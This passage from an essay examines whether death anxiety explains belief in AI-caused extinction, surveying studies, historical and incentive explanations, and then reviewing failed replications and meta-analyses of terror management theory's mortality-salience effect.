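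In *Beyond Fear and Feelings Toward Technological Singularity*, Coelho, Monteiro and colleagues (2025) asked 159 Americans how much they feared the singularity, but didn't measure their fear of death. One of the seven statements used to measure fear of the singularity was about AI surpassing human intelligence and becoming uncontrollable. Religiosity had a weak positive correlation with this fear (0.15), which wasn't statistically significant. If belief in AI doom filled a gap left by religion, less religious people should have been more afraid. More religious people did expect worse consequences (0.21), but these included much milder harms than extinction, such as loneliness.

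The closest experiment, reported in *Going under Dr. Robot's knife* (2024), tested how 196 people responded to a robot that performs surgery without a human surgeon. Participants read about either a more or a less humanlike robot, with or without a reminder of death. Without the reminder, people trusted the more humanlike robot more. The reminder raised trust in the less humanlike robot to about the same level and made people more willing to have the operation. Thinking about death therefore made people more favourable to an autonomous machine. However, people who are worried about dying may well want a surgeon. The result shows that death anxiety doesn't automatically produce a fear of intelligent machines, but it doesn't show how death anxiety affects beliefs about machines that might kill people.

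### Explanations that don't involve death

Ben Landau-Taylor offers a historical explanation in *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, 2026). He finds no popular fear of civilisation-ending technology during the Industrial Revolution, or even in the 1860s, when some intellectuals worried that coal would run out. The fear spread suddenly after the First World War. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin told parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly from the air. Fears of nuclear war, overpopulation, pollution, global warming and AI followed. Landau-Taylor thinks the two world wars destroyed people's faith in progress and left a lasting belief that humanity will destroy itself with its inventions.

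People in 1860 knew they were going to die, so the fear of death can't by itself explain why these predictions became popular after 1918. This is a serious problem for the simplest version of the death anxiety account. Terror management theorists could say that culture determines what form the fear takes, and that earlier generations feared the Last Judgment instead. But then historical changes, rather than the fear of death, would explain most of the predictions' rise in popularity.

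Landau-Taylor also describes how each prediction spreads. Careful thinkers describe something that could destroy civilisation in principle, some of them add a vivid account of how it might happen soon, and activists and journalists drop the caveats. After twenty or thirty years, most people lose interest. He doesn't conclude that AI is safe, and he says each prediction needs to be judged on its technical merits. The record of failed predictions is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of extinction. This reasoning doesn't apply to predictions of famine or flooded cities, because those disasters would have left plenty of survivors.

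Others point to incentives. The AI researcher Andrew Ng describes several in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*. Large AI companies can use fear to get governments to burden their competitors with regulation. Entrepreneurs can impress investors, because a technology that could destroy the world sounds valuable. Individuals get attention and praise for a mild warning, so they make a stronger one, and then feel bound to be consistent. Religion News Service reports that the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna similarly think extinction scenarios make AI seem "godlike".

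Incentives probably explain some of what companies say in public, but they don't explain as well why people with nothing to sell worry about AI extinction. A feeling of powerlessness may be a better explanation. Karen Douglas, a social psychologist who studies conspiracy theories, told Scientific American in *Psychology Reveals the Comforts of the Apocalypse* that conspiracy theorists and people who expect the apocalypse seem to share this feeling, often together with mistrust of authority. Many people do feel powerless over AI, and with some reason, since a few companies make most of the decisions.

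### Replies from people who take the risk seriously

People can check the reasons for expecting AI to cause extinction, whatever anyone feels about death. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) sets out the reasoning of the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who argues that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligent AI. He says such a guarantee would require writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a hundred years or more. Software engineers can judge whether that comparison is fair without knowing whether he fears death.

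Much of the public argument is about questions of this kind. Koçak and colleagues used language models to break down the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. Optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and their views about cause and effect. For example, Yampolskiy and the computer scientist Yann LeCun, an optimist, both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. The reasons people give on a podcast may not be the ones that convinced them, and the researchers don't claim they are.

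Others reverse the explanation, much as de Grey does with ageing. PauseAI, which campaigns to pause development of the most powerful AI, cites the denial of death as one reason people dismiss the risk. According to PauseAI's *The difficult psychology of existential risk*, people usually react first with ridicule and disbelief, then look for a less frightening explanation, such as that the scientists are in a cult or that technology companies are paying them.

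The studies of soul belief give this some support, since they suggest that people who don't believe in an afterlife resist predictions of extinction. PauseAI's strongest example is Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, who said of his own slowness to worry, "I think that I didn't want to think too much about it". But Bengio was talking about how hard it is to accept that your life's work might be dangerous, which is a different motive for disbelief from the fear of death. And if campaigners attribute criticism to denial, they have the same problem as Becker, who admitted that nobody could lose an argument that way.

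In *What AI Has To Do With Death*, Alex Sarkissian, a Buddhist chaplain who supports people at the end of life, thinks the denial of death underlies Silicon Valley's hopes for AI. But Sarkissian doesn't think it explains public worry about extinction, and considers that worry a sensible reaction to a fragile world.

### Does it matter where a belief comes from?

Thelot concludes that if death anxiety makes many people believe in AI extinction, warnings about it should count for less. This is a debunking argument, which uses an explanation of why people hold a belief as a reason to take that belief less seriously. A belief that comes from fear can still be true, so concluding that it must be false would commit the genetic fallacy, the mistake of rejecting a claim just because of where it came from.

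The weaker conclusion can be reasonable, though, for someone who is relying on other people's judgement. Here is an example with invented numbers. You think there is a 10% chance that some claim about AI is true, and you can't assess it yourself. People who look into it accept it with probability 0.6 if it's true and 0.2 if it's false. You learn that one of them accepts it. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it's true is now

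(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.06 / 0.24 = 25%.

Now suppose that anxiety makes half of these people accept the claim regardless of the evidence, while the other half judge it as before. The chance that a person accepts it rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 if it's true, and to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if it's false. By the same calculation, the chance that the claim is true given that one person believes it is 0.08 / 0.62, or about 13%. One person's belief is still evidence for the claim, but much weaker evidence than before.

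Disbelief is also weaker evidence if denial causes some of it. If everyone judges the claim on the evidence, one person's rejection of it should lower your estimate of its probability from 10% to about 5%. If denial makes half of people reject it regardless of the evidence, one person's rejection should lower your estimate only to about 8%.

| What one person thinks | Everyone judges the evidence | Half decide regardless |
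|---|---|---|
| Accepts the claim | 25% | 13% |
| Rejects the claim | 5% | 8% |

So a debunker needs to show that anxiety distorts belief more than denial distorts disbelief, and by roughly how much. None of the studies above provides such a figure. It would also help to know which people are anxious, because in the example an anxious person's acceptance should leave your estimate at 10%, while anyone else's should still raise it to 25%.

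These discounts apply only when you treat someone's belief as evidence. If you can follow their argument, you can check its steps, and the person's fear has no bearing on whether those steps are sound. Ng agrees, despite the list of incentives. He says that people's motives are hard to guess and that he prefers to argue about the merits of particular policies.

Something other than evidence can strengthen a belief without making it exaggerated. Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, suspect that people worry too much about hostile AI because of Skynet, the computer that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films. But they also imagine a film that makes people worry more about climate change without offering any new evidence. If people had been worrying too little before, the film would bring them closer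 to the right amount. Fear of death could likewise bring people closer to the right amount of worry about AI. To find out whether it has, someone would need to estimate how dangerous AI is, which Agar and Vilaça don't attempt.

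## Whether reminders of death have the effects the theory predicts

Most of the arguments in the last two sections assume that thinking about death makes people defend their beliefs. For a long time there seemed to be little reason to doubt this. In 2010 Burke, Martens and Faucher combined 277 experiments and found an average effect of about d = 0.82. If that figure is right, the average person who has just thought about death shows more of the predicted response than about 79% of people who have thought about something else.

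Since then, several groups have repeated the basic experiments with larger samples, often preregistering their plans. Most found no sign of worldview defence.

### The 1994 experiment and Many Labs 4

In 1994 Greenberg and his colleagues published a study that became a standard demonstration of the effect. Americans imagined either their own death or watching television. They then read one essay praising the United States and one criticising it, and rated the writers. Those who had imagined their death preferred the pro-American writer more strongly than those who had imagined watching television.

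Klein, Cook and colleagues (2022) repeated this experiment across the United States in *Many Labs 4*. They wanted to know whether replications work better when the original researchers help, not to test terror management theory, so they looked for a finding that would probably replicate but might depend on know-how. Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff report that the project recruited 21 labs and randomly chose about half to follow a procedure based on the 1994 paper and on long exchanges with several of the original researchers. The other labs had to design their own version and couldn't ask experts for advice. Neither group found the effect, so the team couldn't tell whether the original researchers' help makes a difference.

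The pooled estimate was g = 0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.17. The preprint, Klein, Cook and colleagues (2019), reports 21 labs and 2,220 people, but the main analysis in the published paper covers only 17 labs and about 1,550 people, because the researchers left out the smallest labs and any data collected before the preregistration was posted. The width of the interval fits the smaller sample. Two equal groups totalling 1,550 people would give a margin of error of about 1.96 × 2/√1,550 = 0.10 on either side, while 2,220 people would give 0.08.

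Even the top of that interval is only about a fifth of the 2010 average.

### Did the replicators break their own rules?

Chatard, Hirschberger and Pyszczynski objected in 2020 that Klein and colleagues hadn't followed their own preregistration. Chatard's group read it as requiring at least 40 people per condition in each lab, and some labs had fewer. When the group analysed only the labs that met this requirement, they found a significant effect in the predicted direction.

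Departing from a preregistered plan is a fault, since the plan is meant to stop researchers from choosing the analysis after seeing the results. But a lab with 60 participants gives a noisier estimate, not one biased against the effect, and a pooled analysis already gives noisy estimates less weight. Chatard and colleagues also limited their main analyses to the labs that had received expert advice, which left seven labs and 699 people.

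Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues, in *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, reanalysed the data to see how much these choices mattered. They used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predicted the data. A Bayes factor of 5 against an effect means that the results were five times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one. These are some of their results:

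| Data included | People | Estimated effect (95% interval) | Bayes factor against an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klein and colleagues' main sample | 1,544 | 0.02 (−0.12 to 0.16) | 5.4 |
| Chatard and colleagues' seven labs | 699 | 0.08 (−0.12 to 0.28) | 2.2 |
| The same labs, only people who identified strongly as American | 225 | 0.18 (−0.12 to 0.49) | 0.8 |
| All complete data | 2,211 | 0.01 (−0.11 to 0.12) | 10.3 |

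The smaller samples look better for the theory, but mainly because they contain too little information to count for or against it. Hoogeveen and colleagues then analysed all 45 distinct samples that the exclusion rules could produce. All but two favoured no effect, and those two favoured an effect by less than 2 to 1. An earlier version of this work, *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4* (2020), reached much the same conclusion.

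This reanalysis mostly compared no effect with an effect of around 0.4. The data are good evidence against an effect of that size, but much weaker evidence against an effect of 0.07, which would look almost the same as no effect.

The timing may also have affected the results. The labs collected their data between September 2016 and May 2017, around the election of Donald Trump, when American students may have had unusual feelings about patriotic essays. At least one of the original authors had said that they wouldn't run the study then. Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff say they took steps to address the timing, and they accept that the effect might appear only in some political climates.

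The social psychologist Roy Baumeister thinks the effect is real. He has disputed terror management theory for more than thirty years, but he says his own laboratory has replicated the effect over a dozen times. He suspects that people who take part in large replications often don't engage with the task. His testimony is somewhat more credible because he has no theory of his own to defend here. But we don't know how many of his laboratory's attempts failed, which makes the successes weaker evidence.

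### Other failed replications

*Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* (Sætrevik and Sjåstad, 2022) reports two preregistered experiments with pro-patriotic and anti-patriotic essays, one with 101 Norwegian students in a laboratory and the other with 784 Americans online. In both, people who had written about death were very slightly less patriotic than those who had written about toothache, by 0.04 and 0.01 standard deviations. The Norwegian sample was too small to rule out a modest effect, but the American one had an 80% chance of detecting an effect a quarter as large as the 2010 average.

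Lack of engagement doesn't seem to explain the American result. Sætrevik and Sjåstad read every answer to the opening questions and found that 98% were relevant, so people had thought about death at least long enough to answer sensibly.

Treger, Benau and Timko (2023), in *Not so terrifying after all*, report five more failures. They had planned to build on the basic effect rather than test it, for instance by asking whether losing all one's friends would have the same effect as thinking about death, and they hadn't preregistered the studies. When they pooled the five studies, the average effect was close to zero.

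Two of the studies repeated the bond question that Rosenblatt and colleagues asked judges. In one, people who had written about death set an average bond of $383, compared with $328 for everyone else. In the other, the average was $244 for people who had written about death and $321 for people who had written about dental pain. Neither difference was significant, and the two were in opposite directions.

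One of these studies also asked 47 people to write about all human life suddenly coming to an end. They set bonds similar to those set by people who had written about dental pain, and judged a critic of America about as harshly. The group was small, but its results don't support the idea that thinking about extinction triggers worldview defence.

Treger and colleagues ran most of their studies online and suggest that the standard questions may not work there. But their fifth study, which took place mostly in a laboratory, also failed to find the predicted effect.

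### Do the questions even bring death to mind?

According to the theory, worldview defence occurs because thoughts of death have become more accessible. If the questions about death don't produce such thoughts, the failed replications haven't really tested the theory. Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, tested whether the questions have this effect, using 3,447 students from 22 labs in 11 countries.

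The students wrote about either their own death or dental pain. Half of each group then went straight to a word task, while the other half first read an article about a renovated hotel and answered questions on it. In one version of the word task, students completed 25 word fragments, six of which could become death-related words. In the other, they made words from a jumble of letters.

The questions brought death to mind, but only a little. Students who had written about death completed the fragments with an average of 0.17 more death words than students who had written about dental pain (95% interval 0.06 to 0.29).

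The dual-process account predicts more death words after a distraction. Instead, students who read the hotel article produced on average 0.20 *fewer* death words than those who went straight to the fragments. If the groups were about equal in size, writing about death added roughly 0.27 death words immediately and about 0.07 after the delay.

This result is a serious problem for the account and for the usual experiment. If Rife and colleagues are right, researchers who insert a delay before measuring worldview defence have been waiting until most of the effect has worn off. The result also undermines a common explanation for failed replications, that the delay was too short. Rife and colleagues point out that their findings could have a much simpler explanation, since writing about any topic brings related words to mind for a while. To show that the effect of thinking about death is special,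 researchers would need to compare death with other topics.

However, a 2015 meta-analysis by Steinman and Updegraff found more death words in studies with longer delays. The new data also come from an unusual period, about a year beginning in spring 2020, though Rife and colleagues think the pandemic should have made thoughts of death more accessible, if anything.

Psychologists who had caught an error in an earlier version of the analysis published a reply. They accept that the timing contradicts the suppression account, but dispute what the study implies about worldview defence. Even among students who had just written about death, only 23% produced any death word from the jumbled letters, and the reply suggests that worldview defence may begin only when thoughts of death are stronger. It compares this to testing whether heat causes pain with hotplates that are only warm. One plate can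 feel reliably warmer than another without being hot enough to hurt, so the test would wrongly suggest that heat doesn't cause pain. The psychologists also think the pandemic could have weakened the reminder, because people were already coping with thoughts of death.

The hotplate argument could explain why Many Labs 4 failed to replicate the effect, but it makes the earlier successes harder to understand. About four fifths of the experiments in the 2010 meta-analysis used essentially the same two questions. If those questions are too weak to trigger worldview defence, it's puzzling that small studies using them so often found large effects.

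### How a literature can exaggerate an effect

One possible explanation is publication bias, the tendency for studies with significant results to be published more often than studies without them. This distorts the published results of small studies the most, because studies with low statistical power tend to reach significance only when they overestimate the effect.

Statistical power is the chance that a study will find a significant effect if the effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. To reach this when comparing two groups, at the usual 5% threshold for significance, they need roughly

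people per group = 15.7 / d²

For d = 0.82 this gives 23, and a correction for small samples raises it to about 25. For d = 0.07 it gives about 3,200.

| True effect (d) | People per group for 80% power | Power with 25 per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | about 25 | about 80% |
| 0.37 | about 120 | about 25% |
| 0.07 | about 3,200 | about 6% |

Sætrevik and Sjåstad calculate that the median experiment in the 2010 meta-analysis had about 23 people per condition. That is nearly enough to detect the effect reliably if its true size is 0.82. If the true size is 0.07, such a study is almost useless, because it would produce a significant result barely more often than the 5% expected when there is no effect.

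A significant result from such a study would also be badly misleading. With 25 people per group, a difference has to reach about 0.57 standard deviations to be significant. So if the true effect were 0.07 and journals printed only significant results in the predicted direction, the published effects would average about 0.7, close to what Burke and colleagues found.

Unpublished studies can't be the whole explanation, though. If the true effect were 0.07, only about 4% of these small studies would find a significant effect in the predicted direction, so it would take more than 6,000 experiments to produce 277 such results. Either the true effect in many of the early studies was larger, or researchers reached significance in other ways. For example, they could have measured several outcomes and reported the best one, or decided which participants to exclude after looking at the data. Preregistration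 makes both harder.

### Two readings of 800 studies

Newer meta-analyses try to correct for these problems. Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects*, found a much smaller average effect than Burke and colleagues had. Treger and colleagues report that average as g = 0.34, and add that worldview defence in particular didn't hold up well once the analysis corrected for publication bias.

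In *Managing the terror of publication bias*, Chen, Benjamin and colleagues (2025) applied several methods of correcting for publication bias to between 643 and 825 studies and got conflicting results. Some methods gave a significant overall effect. Another, which estimates the result of a study with no sampling error, gave an effect of zero or slightly opposite to the predicted direction. Chen and colleagues concluded that at least some of the studies had detected a real effect, but that most were too small and many individual findings may be spurious. They advise replicators to assume a correlation of r = 0.18, which is about d = 0.37, and to follow expert guidance strictly.

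The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack analysed the same data in *R.I.P Terror Management* and reached a much harsher conclusion. He used z-curve, which estimates from the strength of the published results what share of all studies, including unpublished ones, would have come out significant. His estimate was 11%, with an interval from 5% to 21%. Because the interval includes the 5% that chance alone would produce, he says the data can't rule out that every significant result is a false positive.

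Chen and colleagues estimate that an exact repeat of a typical successful study would succeed only 19% to 25% of the time, and Schimmack doesn't dispute that this is very low. They disagree mainly about whether the studies vary. Chen and colleagues see a mixture of good and bad experiments, in which case an average near zero could hide real effects in the good ones. Schimmack found no clear evidence of this variation, apart from 15 studies with results too strong to be explained by chance. He notes that errors or fraud could explain them.

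Chen and colleagues ask whether any of the findings in the literature are real, while Schimmack asks whether anyone can tell which ones are, and he thinks nobody can.

Chen and colleagues suggest about 200 people per group, which would give a study roughly 95% power if d is 0.37. Schimmack expects less than 50% power with the same numbers, because he thinks the true effect is smaller. His analysis fails to rule out an effect of zero but doesn't show that the effect is zero, which is a weaker result than his title implies. Even on Chen and colleagues' more generous reading, there is little reason to trust any single small experiment, including the study of life extension with about eleven men per article.

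### Can any result count against the theory?

Some critics think better experiments won't settle whether reminders of death have the predicted effects, because terror management theorists can explain any result. The theorists could account for either a rise or a fall in secular people's fear of AI extinction, and they could attribute a null result to the procedure.

Sætrevik and Sjåstad expected people who thought about death to promise more of an imaginary lottery prize to friends and charities, so that more people would remember them. In the American experiment, these people promised slightly less. They note that one could easily explain this afterwards, for instance by saying that threatened people hold on to their resources. They decline to do so, because neither result supports an explanation that fits both.

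Lakens (2022) describes a "protective belt" of extra assumptions around a theory. When a replication fails, defenders can blame one of these assumptions, such as the suitability of the materials or participants, instead of the theory. Lakens argues that they can't do this when the original researchers were free to design the best possible test. Many Labs 4 nearly meets this standard. Several of the original authors gave detailed advice, but one objected to the timing, and Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff say that nobody should read the advice as an endorsement.

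Pyszczynski and his colleagues defend the theory by arguing that science normally progresses when researchers take unexpected results seriously and refine a theory to account for them, as they did after Ochsmann's early failure. Treger and colleagues agree, despite their own five failures, and think there is too much supporting evidence to dismiss the theory outright.

That is a reasonable answer if the refined theory makes a new prediction that could fail but succeeds. The dual-process account made such a testable prediction about when death words should come to mind, and the largest test so far found the reverse. So the charge that no result can count against the theory is too strong, at least for its more specific parts. The broad claim that people manage their fear of death through culture is much harder to test, because it doesn't specify who should react, to what, how soon or by how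 much.

Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff ask terror management researchers to supply those details before collecting any data, and then show the basic effect in a large preregistered study. Sætrevik and Sjåstad wrote in 2022 that they knew of no laboratory experiment that had done this successfully.
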